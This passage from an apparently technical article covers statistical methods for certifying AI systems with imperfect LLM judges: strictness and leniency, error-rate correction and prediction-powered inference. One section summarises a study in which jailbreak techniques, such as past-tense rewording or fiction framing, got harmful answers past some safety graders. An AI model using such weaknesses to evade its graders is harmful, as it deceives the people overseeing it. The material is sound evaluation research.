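Examiners have a similar problem, since an exam judges a candidate near the pass mark less reliably than one far from it. In the 1970s, the measurement theorists Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a dependability index for exams with a fixed pass mark. Apart from a small statistical correction, it is

Φ(λ) = [σ² + (μ − λ)²] / [σ² + (μ − λ)² + ε²],

where λ is the pass mark, μ is the candidates' mean score, σ² is the variance of their true scores, and ε² is the error variance of a single candidate's score. The index approaches 1 as the mean score moves away from the pass mark in either direction.

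With a single AI agent, there is no spread between candidates, so σ² is zero. With a corrected bar, the distance from the pass mark is Jm and the error variance is q(1 − q)/n. These quantities also determine how many trials a test needs. On a 91-trial test with the same judge and 5% error rates, the index is 0.91 for agent A and 0.22 for agent B.

The index alone therefore gives little information about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how misleading it can be. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain. Because Zhu had chosen which facts to include, the correct marks were known in advance. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each fact was present, and its output was usable for 180 answers. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent facts (b)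 and rejected 0.1% of the present ones (a).

Zhu then supposed that an answer passes if it contains at least a given number of facts, and compared the index with the share of answers that the judge passed or failed correctly:

| Facts needed to pass | Correct verdicts by the judge | Index from the judge's marks | Index from the correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
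| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The second column supports the weak claim about margins. When the pass mark rose from four facts to six, wrong verdicts rose from 4% to 10%, even though the judge's marks were the same. The answers contained about 5.5 facts on average, so more of them were close to a pass mark of six, where one wrongly accepted fact could change the verdict.

The last column shows why the index cannot measure the judge's accuracy. A perfect scorer would still get only 0.54 to 0.68, because the index is calculated as if the ten facts were a sample from a larger set, so chance variation in which facts were chosen counts as error. At pass marks of four and five, the judge gets a higher index than the perfect scorer because its leniency raised the average score by about half a fact, moving that average further from the pass mark.

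Two other statistics from exam theory had similar problems. KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the candidates, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at its measured 4.7%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail matches the candidate's true standing on a wider set of possible items. With five facts needed to pass, it was 78% for the correct marks and 81% for the judge's.

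The experiment used one judge and artificial answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so the judge's error rates are probably lower than they would be on realistic work. If each unusable output counts as a wrong verdict, the judge's accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 93% to 80%. But the problem with the statistics comes from how they are defined, so it would arise with other judges too.

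All three statistics are attractive because they need no trusted labels. But a developer who relies on them could conclude that a judge is good when the systems tested are just far from the bar or vary widely in quality. Zhu recommends instead reporting the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates against trusted labels, both overall and for each line of the checklist. In the experiment, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might have removed more than a quarter of the errors.

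## Strict and lenient evaluators

Two equally accurate evaluators can give opposite verdicts on the same system if one errs mostly by failing good trials and the other errs mostly by passing bad ones. Signal detection theory describes this difference.

### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that the evaluator reduces each trial to one number, the strength of the evidence that the trial was compliant, and passes the trial if that number is above a cut-off. The evidence is noisy, since a correct refusal can look unhelpful and a forbidden refund can look like good service. The numbers for compliant trials form a bell curve, and those for violations form an overlapping bell curve with a lower average. In the standard version of the theory, both curves have the same width.

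The evaluator's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centers. The evaluator is strict if c is positive and lenient if c is negative. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) explain in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that the task and the observer's abilities limit sensitivity, while the observer largely chooses the criterion.

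Compliant trials that score below the cut-off are false fails, and violations that score above it are false passes. Raising the cut-off increases the false-fail rate a and reduces the false-pass rate b. Lowering it does the opposite, so only a higher d′ can reduce both.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting 1 − a against b for every possible cut-off. When d′ is zero, the curve is a diagonal line. As d′ rises, the curve bows toward the top left corner, where there are no errors. J is the height of a point on the curve above the diagonal, so it changes as the cut-off moves even though d′ stays the same. J is greatest when the cut-off is at the midpoint.

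Both quantities can be calculated from the error rates:

d′ = z(1 − a) − z(b) and c = −½[z(1 − a) + z(b)],

where z turns a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

### One sensitivity, many effective bars

Take an evaluator with a d′ of 2 and a pass threshold of 90%. Moving only the cut-off gives these results:

| Criterion (c) | a | b | J | Accuracy on an even mix of trials | Effective bar |
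|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (strict) | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | 74% | Out of reach |
| 0 (balanced) | 16% | 16% | 0.68 | 84% | Out of reach |
| −0.5 | 7% | 31% | 0.62 | 81% | 95% |
| −0.72 | 4% | 39% | 0.57 | 78% | 90% |
| −1 (lenient) | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 74% | 84% |

The balanced cut-off has the best accuracy and the highest J, but a flawless system would score only 84% and fail. The lenient cut-off passes half of all violations, so agent C, whose true rate is 85%, averages 90.6% and usually passes. To keep the effective bar at 90%, b must be nine times a, which requires a fairly lenient evaluator.

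The strict and lenient evaluators have the same d′, the same J and the same accuracy on an even mix of trials, but the strict one fails every system, while the lenient one passes some that fall short of the threshold by six points. A developer therefore can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a margin is safe.

Real models show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether a situation calls for action. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, two small models scored 65% and 64% when examples that needed the tool and examples that didn't were weighted equally. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

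### The best cut-off for a trial and for a verdict

The best cut-off depends on how common violations are and what each mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the expected value of a cut-off as the sum of the payoffs of the four outcomes, each weighted by its probability. At the best cut-off, a small move in either direction gains nothing, because the cost of the extra false fails equals the saving from the violations caught. If a false pass costs K times as much as a false fail, this happens at

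c = ln[K(1 − p)/p]/d′.

With K = 1, the formula maximizes accuracy and matches the one that Maniscalco and colleagues derive. For a d′ of 2 and a true rate of 90%, it gives c = −1.1, so the evaluator passes 54% of violations and the effective bar falls to about 81%. A developer who tunes an evaluator for accuracy on mostly compliant trials will therefore make it lenient, and increasingly so as the share of compliant trials rises. When 99% of trials are compliant, as with agent A, the most accurate cut-off passes about 90% of violations.

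The relative harm of the two errors can reverse this. If a false pass is nine times as harmful as a false fail, the best cut-off at a true rate of 90% is the balanced one, but no system can then pass an uncorrected 90% bar. The balanced cut-off might suit a monitor that blocks individual actions, where each mistake does its own harm. A judge that works well on individual trials may need a different bar for a verdict on the whole system.

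The formula also requires p, which the test is supposed to measure. Retuning the judge for each system would change the effective bar from one system to the next.

### From trials to whole systems

The same theory works for whole systems if the evidence is a system's score and the cut-off is the pass mark. Repeated tests of a good system form one bell curve of scores, and repeated tests of a bad system form another. For systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is roughly

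J(p₁ − p₂)√n / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is a measured pass rate between the two. The separation therefore grows with J, with the gap in true rates and with the square root of the number of trials.

Agent B (92%) should pass a 90% bar and agent C (85%) should fail. In a 400-trial test, a perfect evaluator separates their scores by about 4.4 standard deviations. With a d′ of 2, the balanced evaluator separates them by about 2.3 and the lenient one by about 2.5. The lenient evaluator does slightly better despite its lower J because it moves both scores closer to 100%, where scores vary less.

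Neither separation helps if the pass mark is in the wrong place. Under the balanced evaluator the agents average 79% and 74%, so both fail a 90% pass mark. Under the lenient one they average 94% and 91%, so agent B nearly always passes and agent C passes about two tests in three. A pass mark halfway between the two agents' averages would give the wrong verdict on either agent only about 10% to 13% of the time. Most of the wrong verdicts in this example therefore come from not adjusting the pass mark for the evaluator's strictness or leniency, and comparatively few come from poor discrimination.

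### Eight graders and the same 900 responses

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, tested how much a safety score depends on the grader. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine published techniques for getting around a model's safety training, and collected one response to each of the 900 prompts from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Eight language models then graded the same responses under the same instructions, as a refusal, an evasion, compliance with the harmful request, or gibberish. (Compliance with the request is a violation of the safety requirement, so it counts as a failed trial here.)

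The graders found violations in anywhere from 0% to 19.9% of the responses. At a 90% bar, four of the eight would pass the model and four would fail it. The study's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 violations. Treating its labels as correct for the moment, Bin Safi's counts give the following sensitivities and criteria for the other seven:

| Grader | Responses passed | Violations caught (of 128) | Other responses failed (of 772) | d′ | c |
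|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.1% | 5 | 3 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 42 | 9 | 1.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.6% | 60 | 7 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.1% | 121 | 40 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.8% | 119 | 45 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.1% | 117 | 62 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 5 looks like a difference in strictness. Llama's d′ is a little lower, but with a balanced cut-off and the same d′ it would have passed about 77% of the responses, fewer than Claude passed.

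The smallest graders are harder to classify. Llama 3.1 8B never used the violation label, so its pass rate is uninformative, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of responses because most were plain refusals. It labelled 96 of the 128 violations evasive, but only 84 of the other 772 responses, so it was clearly not marking at random. If evasions counted as failures, its d′ would be about 1.9, though much of that comes from telling refusals from everything else, which is easy. The same change would raise Gemma 2 9B's d′ from 0.9 to 2.7. In the simple theory, moving the cut-off should not change d′, so a single d′ value does not describe these graders well.

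Bin Safi's explanation is that the instructions describe evasion partly by its style, such as drifting into fiction or a general overview, and several of the attacks present harmful answers in those styles. Llama 3.1 8B caught none of the 63 violations obtained by rewording the request in the past tense. Size alone does not explain the failures, since gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the much larger model in its family.

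The reference grader may be too lenient. Based on human volunteers' labels for a sample, an estimated 28% of the 900 responses were violations, twice the reference grader's figure. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 41%), but it suggests that many of the "other responses failed" in the table were violations. It would also put the model's true compliance rate near 72%, about 18 points below the bar. Half of the graders would have passed the model anyway, so even a wide negative margin did not reliably prevent a false pass.

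Some apparent strictness comes from the definition of a violation. Claude Opus 5 graded a companion set of 900 responses from another model. Three decisions made after the first labeling, including how to treat answers that explain how to prevent the harm, raised the share it counted as non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points but hardly changed the share it counted as violations. The same grader reading the same text would therefore have given very different pass rates depending on whether the model was required to refuse explicitly or to avoid providing harmful information.

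### Four evaluators of customer-service agents

Im's customer-service episodes, which came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, let us compare evaluators with human labels instead of with another model. The four main evaluators were the built-in scoring, the lenient judge, the same judge with the policy document, and the database-change rule. Two annotators, who could not see the evaluators' verdicts, answered separate questions about each of 120 episodes: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. Im weighted the episodes so that the results would represent all 2,160.

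For task correctness, the published error rates convert to these values:

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient language-model judge | 58% | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Strongest judge, without the policy | 74% | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Rule that checks for a database change | 77% | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Benchmark's built-in scoring | 82% | 1.8 | +0.1 |

The last two rows are close to the worked example. They have almost the same sensitivity, so the criterion accounts for the large difference between their effective bars (out of reach for the built-in scoring, 86% for the rule). The lenient judge discriminates poorly and passes nearly everything, so a stricter cut-off alone would not make it a good evaluator.

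The rule has no adjustable cut-off, though, and its leniency comes from a kind of error it cannot detect. Annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of them, including every forbidden change. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. No cut-off could catch these, because the rule never checks what changed. An agent that mostly fails in this way would face a much higher b than the average of 50%.

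On policy compliance, the four evaluators agreed with the human labels in 59.5% to 67.2% of episodes, while answering "compliant" every time would have agreed in 68.8%. The evaluators may still have had some ability to detect violations. A balanced evaluator with a d′ of 0.9 would agree only 67% of the time on the same mix, also less than always answering "compliant", but would reach 73% with the most accurate cut-off. Im does not split the policy errors by direction, so the results can't show whether the cut-off was badly placed or discrimination was poor. The annotators' disagreements on this question would also make any evaluator look less sensitive than it is.

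With the policy document in its prompt, the strongest judge passed none of the 52 episodes in which the task was handled incorrectly, but it failed about 74% of the correct ones. Im concludes that the policy made the judge stricter and not more discriminating. It certainly became stricter, but a measured b of zero leaves d′ too uncertain to tell whether it also became more discriminating. If the true b were 1%, d′ would be about 1.7, higher than without the policy, but if it were 5% or 6%, which 52 episodes can't rule out, d′ would be about 0.9 to 1.0, which is lower.

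### What moves a judge's cut-off

To isolate strictness, an experiment has to keep the work and the evidence the same and change something that should not matter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each recommendation either was right or broke one criterion, and when it broke one, a review revealing the problem was always on screen. The researchers varied how fully the recommending assistant described the steps it had supposedly taken to check its answer.

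Here, a detailed account of the assistant's work made the judges stricter, contrary to the common concern that it would fool them. When the reviews were not labeled by restaurant, replacing no account with a detailed one raised the false-fail rate from 39% to 60% and lowered the false-pass rate from 1.4% to zero. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. Giving the detailed account would lower a flawless assistant's score from 61% to 40%. With an even mix of right and wrong recommendations, the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a false pass did about fifteen times as much harm as a false fail.

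Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the criterion, because d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The evidence that false fails rose is solid, but the evidence that d′ held steady is weaker. The judges caught nearly every error, and at such extreme rates d′ depends heavily on the statistical correction that keeps it finite. Harder-to-spot errors would test this better. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, and labeling each review with its restaurant substantially reduced the false fails.

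A judge's prompt also affects how lenient it is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On one subset of the test, some judges made only false passes and others only false fails. Switching from the basic prompt to the longest one cut the study's leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy. A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions and checks only its accuracy could therefore move the effective pass threshold without noticing.

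Current judges seem lenient more often than strict, at least for agents that operate computers. In *OSReward* (2026), wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. Because these ratios compare counts, they also depend on how many attempts in the benchmark had failed and do not give a or b directly.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that strictness can be specific to a particular model. When deciding whether an action was warranted, one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was biased toward acting and another release of the same model was biased against it. The researchers also tested 16 models with reversed questions, so that "no" meant acting, and found that for four of them most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". A judge that must answer "pass" or "fail"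 could plausibly have a similar preference, and swapping the wording would be an easy way to check. The researchers could also shift a model's criterion by adjusting its internal activations, without significantly changing its sensitivity. They warn, however, that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so a judge that looks balanced on one set of trials may be strict or lenient on another.

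## Noisy-label learning and correcting the threshold

A developer who knows an evaluator's error rates can move the pass threshold to cancel out the evaluator's strictness or leniency. In practice, the developer must estimate those rates from a limited number of trusted labels, and errors in the estimates limit how small a margin a test can detect. Research on noisy-label learning deals with the similar problem of training a program on examples that are sometimes mislabeled.

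### What wrong labels do to a learner

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved an early result in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Suppose a learner must pick one of N rules for telling positive examples from negative ones, and each training label is wrong with the same probability e, which is called symmetric noise. If the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, then

2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

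examples are enough to keep the rule's true error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When both error rates equal e, 1 − 2e is J, so the bound grows as 1/J², just as the length of a corrected test does. The bound is four times as large at e = 25% as with perfect labels, and 25 times as large at e = 40%. But even with 40% of the labels wrong, the learner succeeds if it has enough data.

Noisy-label learning succeeds because it only has to identify the more likely label. In a group of similar items of which a share r are truly positive, the best guess for each item is "positive" if r is above one half. Noise changes the share of positive labels to b + Jr, which is the measured-rate formula applied to one kind of item instead of a whole system. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) uses this equation to recover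 the best guess from noisy data. With symmetric noise the fixed point is one half, so the majority label stays the same. For example, if 70% of the items are positive and 20% of labels are wrong, 62% of the labels are positive and the best guess is still "positive".

Symmetric noise therefore slows learning without biasing the result. But it makes a test with an uncorrected 90% threshold too strict, because the fixed point is far below the threshold.

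Learning theorists also use conditions that limit how many items are hard to classify. Under Tsybakov's margin condition, the share of items with r within h of one half is at most C·hᵏ, where C and k are constants. Under Massart's stricter condition, no items have r within some fixed distance of one half. A learner needs fewer examples when either condition holds, because a small error in estimating r changes the guess only for items with r near one half, and these are rare or absent.

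Zhu, Zhang and Ren apply this to chest X-rays with a large set of automatically extracted labels and a small set checked by experts. They estimate the error rates from the small set and use them to move the threshold for noisy labels from 1/2 to 1/2 + (b − a)/2. They then relabel only the items that are farther from the new threshold than a safety distance, which works like a guard band for single items. They either send the rest to an expert or give them provisional labels.

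### A margin per item and a margin per system

The learner's margin measures how clear-cut an item is, while m measures how far a system's success rate is above the bar. Suppose an agent handles 90% of its conversations perfectly and makes an obvious mistake in the rest. Every conversation is easy to judge, but at a 90% bar the agent has no margin. Another agent that complies 99% of the time, but only has borderline conversations, has a wide margin, though its evaluator will probably make many mistakes. Clear-cut trials help a test by lowering a and b, but they don't raise p.

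The learner's result also depends on the dividing line being at one half. The score in a pass/fail test is an average, so every wrong mark changes it, even if most marks on similar trials are right.

Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, points out that most research on noisy labels is about training models. Fraud-prevention teams also use labeled data to set the score above which a model flags a customer. In that data, undetected fraudsters are labeled "legitimate", so a model that correctly flags them appears to be flagging honest customers. In Tittelfitz's experiments, this inflated the estimated false positive rate (the share of honest customers flagged) by as much as 190%.

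Tittelfitz proved that, among relabeling methods that make equally many errors and get the total amount of fraud right, relabeling the customers a model scores as most suspicious produces the largest underestimate of the share of honest customers the model flags. The relabeling errors fall on the honest customers with high fraud scores, so they hide the model's own mistakes. Tittelfitz suggests correcting the labels by a vote among several small models trained on separate slices of the data. An AI developer who used the system under test to help correct its own test labels would run the same risk.

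### Moving the bar or correcting the score

The corrected bar described earlier is t′ = b + Jt. A developer can instead leave the bar alone and correct the score, by solving the measured-rate formula for p. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published that correction in 1978:

p̂ = (q̂ − b)/J,

where q̂ is the observed score and p̂ the estimated true rate. When J is positive, q̂ is above t′ exactly when p̂ is above t, so the two methods always give the same verdict.

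*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) derives the same correction for training a learner. It changes the penalty on each example so that its average over the noise equals the penalty under the true label. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the method counts a marked success as (1 − b)/J and a marked failure as −b/J. With the airline's judge, these values are about 1.06 and −0.12. Agent B has 88.2% marked successes and 11.8% marked failures, so its corrected average is exactly 92%, its true rate.

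The Rogan–Gladen correction works well when the error-rate estimates are good. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues described earlier, intervals computed from raw scores almost never contained the true rate. With the correction and 200 calibration trials, the 95% interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate.

The correction was also tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide are of very little use for assessing a two-point margin, and not much use for a nine-point one.

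Subtracting a judge's average error from its scores can also work. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, compared several judges that marked the same answers against a fixed pass mark of 50 points. Stricter judges gave lower pass rates, and subtracting each judge's measured offset relative to human markers largely removed the differences. Every judge ranked the systems in the same order, so a developer who looked only at rankings would not have noticed that the pass rates differed.

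Correcting a judge's scores without trusted labels can make them worse. Language-model judges often give longer answers higher scores, and one correction removes the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this correction on machine-written summaries that people had also rated. People also rated longer summaries higher, and the corrected scores identified fewer of the best summaries (the recovery rate fell from 0.52 to 0.43). The correction helped only where people did not also favor longer answers.

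### A test that allows for estimated error rates

*Noisy but Valid*, the paper by Feng and colleagues introduced earlier, turns the corrected bar into a full certification test. The null hypothesis is that the system's true compliance rate is at or below the bar, and the developer certifies the system only if the data reject it. (The paper counts failures, so its failure limit is 1 − t.) The test has four steps:

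1. People label a small random sample of the system's trials, and the judge marks the same trials.
2. The developer estimates a from the compliant trials in this calibration set and b from the non-compliant ones.
3. The judge alone marks a much larger sample of n trials.
4. The system passes if its score on the larger sample is above a pass mark that allows for chance in both samples.

For a 5% risk of certifying a system exactly at the bar, the pass mark is

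t′ + 1.645 √[ t′(1 − t′)/n + t²a(1 − a)/k₁ + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/k₀ ],

where a and b are now estimates, and k₁ and k₀ are the numbers of compliant and non-compliant calibration trials. The first term under the root is the chance variation in the judge's score. The other two are the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

With a 90% bar, 10,000 judge labels, and false-fail and false-pass rates both estimated at 5% from 50 compliant and 50 non-compliant trials, the corrected bar is 86%. If the error rates were known exactly, the pass mark would be 86.6%. Because they are estimates, it rises to 90.6%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-fail rate, since a score near 90% depends mostly on how the judge labels compliant trials.

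### How well the guarantee holds

The paper's first theorem limits the probability of wrongful certification to the chosen level, such as 5%, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. Feng and colleagues call this strict control with finite samples, but the proof relies on a normal approximation and the extra term need not be small. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare. Failures are rare when the bar is high. For example, 100 random trials from agent A would contain only about one violation from which to estimate b.

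The second theorem gives the probability of failing a good system, which falls as the judge improves and as the system moves further above the bar. The third theorem compares the test with an ideal version that knows a and b exactly. With unlimited judge labels, the ideal version always passes a good system, but the practical one still fails some.

Feng and colleagues' synthetic experiments used a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They varied the true failure rate from 1% to 50% and ran each case 1,000 times. The test kept wrongful certifications to about 5%. It missed fewer good systems than a test on the 100 human labels alone when the judge was good, but not when the judge was poor. In one series, they held b at 5% and raised a. The judge clearly helped when a was 5%, but when a was 50% the test did no better than the human labels alone, and sometimes worse.

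The results on real data were similar. Two small language models classified comments from Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, and tweets from a set labeled for hate speech. Larger models judged whether the classifications were right. In a third experiment, judges assessed the safety of the model Alpaca-7B's answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. In all three experiments, the test controlled wrongful certifications, and good judges reduced the number of good systems it missed. On the two classification tasks, the judge helped most when the classifier was weak. The test still fell short of the ideal test in every setting.

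For the Jigsaw comments, the researchers also combined two judge prompts and counted a failure only when both found one. They report that this caught more failures and produced fewer false fails than a single prompt. Requiring agreement should reduce false fails, but the increase in failures caught is puzzling, because requiring agreement cannot catch more failures than either prompt catches alone. The single-prompt judges may have differed in some other way.

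Estimates from small calibration sets can vary widely. In the appendix, four samples of 25 tweets, labeled with the same classifier and judge, gave estimated false-fail rates of 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. In the first sample, the overestimate lowered the corrected bar so far that the judge-based test certified a classifier with a 41% error rate against a limit of 30%. In the second, the judge-based test was right, but the human-only test was wrong because the classifier happened to mislabel only three of the 25 tweets. Feng and colleagues chose these samples because the two tests disagreed, so the samples are not typical.

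### The smallest margin a test can certify

More judge labels shrink only the first term of the pass-mark formula. With an unlimited number, the pass mark is still above the corrected bar by 1.645 times the uncertainty from calibration. A system's expected score is above the corrected bar by Jm. The system therefore passes half the time when these two distances are equal, which gives a smallest certifiable margin of

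m = (1.645/J) √[ t²a(1 − a)/k₁ + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/k₀ ].

With 50 compliant and 50 non-compliant trials, 5% error rates and a 90% bar, a system with a true margin below about 5.1 points fails at least half the time, however many trials the judge marks. By the same approximation, it needs a margin of 7.7 points to pass 80% of the time.

With so few calibration trials the approximation is rough, so it is worth checking against exact binomial probabilities for the same test:

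| True compliance rate | Chance of passing, normal approximation | Chance of passing, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (should fail) | 5% | 1% |
| 92% (agent B) | 16% | 7% |
| 95% | 49% | 44% |
| 99% (agent A) | 90% | Nearly 100% |

The advantage of a wide margin is even larger in the exact figures than in the approximation. Agent A almost always passes and agent B almost never does, even though both agents' true performance is above the pass threshold and the threshold is fully corrected for evaluator error.

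Splitting calibration trials evenly between compliant and non-compliant ones is inefficient here. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling about ten trials of each kind first, then using the judge's estimated error rates and the system's score to decide how to divide the rest. At a 90% bar with equal error rates, the best split is about nine compliant trials for every non-compliant one. A random sample from a system near the bar already has that mix, and using it instead of an even split lowers the smallest certifiable margin from 5.1 to 4.0 points.

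The next table gives the smallest certifiable margin at a 90% bar for several evaluators, assuming the same mix and unlimited judge labels. The last row uses the human labels alone.

| Evaluator | 100 human labels | 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates 5% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| The airline's judge | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Benchmark's built-in scoring | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
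| Strongest judge, without the policy | 15.2 points | 4.8 points |
| No evaluator | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

With 100 human labels, neither of the two evaluators from Im's study could reliably certify even a flawless agent, whose true margin is ten points. The developer would do better to ignore the evaluator and rely on the human labels alone.

These limits also change the earlier test lengths, which assumed known error rates. Agent B needed about 2,200 trials with a judge that made errors 5% of the time. If the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates, agent B needs roughly 900 human labels for an 80% chance of passing, even with unlimited judge labels. A test with human labels alone would need about 1,300, so the judge reduces the human work by about a third but is far from replacing it.

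Halving the smallest certifiable margin takes four times as many human labels. A developer whose system is just above the threshold therefore needs to improve the system, find a better judge, or pay for a lot of human labeling.

### When human labels alone are better

The fourth theorem of Feng and colleagues gives the condition under which the judge-based test misses fewer good systems than the human labels alone, when both samples are large:

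J² > [ t²a(1 − a)/p + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

If the two error rates are equal, a 90% bar gives these limits:

| True compliance rate | Highest error rate at which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 92% | 6.0% |
| 95% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Feng and colleagues say that a moderately imperfect judge may be enough to certify a very safe model, but that safer models need better judges to beat human labels alone. These claims are compatible because they make different comparisons. A wide margin makes a system easier to certify with any method, and especially with human labels, because a system that almost never fails gives almost the same result in every sample. If people label 100 of agent A's conversations and the airline allows four failures, agent A passes more than 99% of the time. A judge with a 5% error rate would also nearly always pass it, so the choice of method hardly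 matters for agent A.

The choice matters more for agents like B, where the judge can help if it is accurate enough. The airline's judge, with error rates of 5% and 10%, only just meets the condition for agent B.

Lee and colleagues derived a similar condition for estimating a score. If the two error rates are equal, a judge with J below 0.71 doesn't help at any true rate. A judge with 5% errors helps for true rates between about 6% and 94%. They checked seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a smaller judge met the condition. Human preferences on Chatbot Arena are partly a matter of taste, so judges applying a written policy might do better, although Im's results for policy compliance are not encouraging.

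### Prediction-powered inference

Other methods correct a judge's score without estimating a and b separately. One is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the judge's score on the large sample and adds the average difference on the calibration set, human labels minus the judge's marks. If people pass 92 of 100 calibration conversations and the judge passes 88 of them, PPI adds four percentage points.

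A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

p̂ = (human pass rate on the calibration set) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large sample − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also proved that for pass/fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give the following standard errors for a judge with 5% errors, 100 human labels and unlimited judge labels:

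| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| PPI | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

The best weight for the judge is about 0.62 for agent B and 0.16 for agent A, so PPI++ gives the judge little weight when the agent rarely fails. The Rogan–Gladen correction and ordinary PPI cannot reduce the judge's weight in this way, which is why both are worse than human labels alone for agent A.

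Experiments by Feng and colleagues gave similar results. PPI methods usually missed fewer good systems than the team's own test, especially with poor judges, although some variants lost their advantage when the judge was very good. None matched the ideal test with known error rates. The team defends its approach because it shows the developer what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing or repairing a judge. PPI++ is probably the better choice for a developer who only wants a verdict.

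However, PPI assumes that the calibration set has the same mix of compliant and non-compliant trials as the test. Suppose the airline calibrates a judge on 50 compliant and 50 non-compliant conversations, and the judge gets 5% of each type wrong. The false passes and false fails cancel, so the judge's pass rate on the set matches the human pass rate and PPI makes no correction. Agent B keeps its raw score of 87.8% and fails. The Rogan–Gladen correction handles this case because it uses a and b, which do not depend on the mix. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the mix changed. The correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same on both sets, which may not hold if the calibration trials came from another system.

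The Rogan–Gladen correction is also unreliable when the judge discriminates poorly, because it divides by J, which is then small. When Fiedler measured J for two judges marking exam answers, the values ranged from 0.67 in mathematics to 0.09 in biology. The 95% interval for the biology value was −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance. Fiedler notes that PPI++ works better at low J, but recommends treating every estimate from such a judge with caution rather than only switching methods.

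### Getting by with fewer human labels

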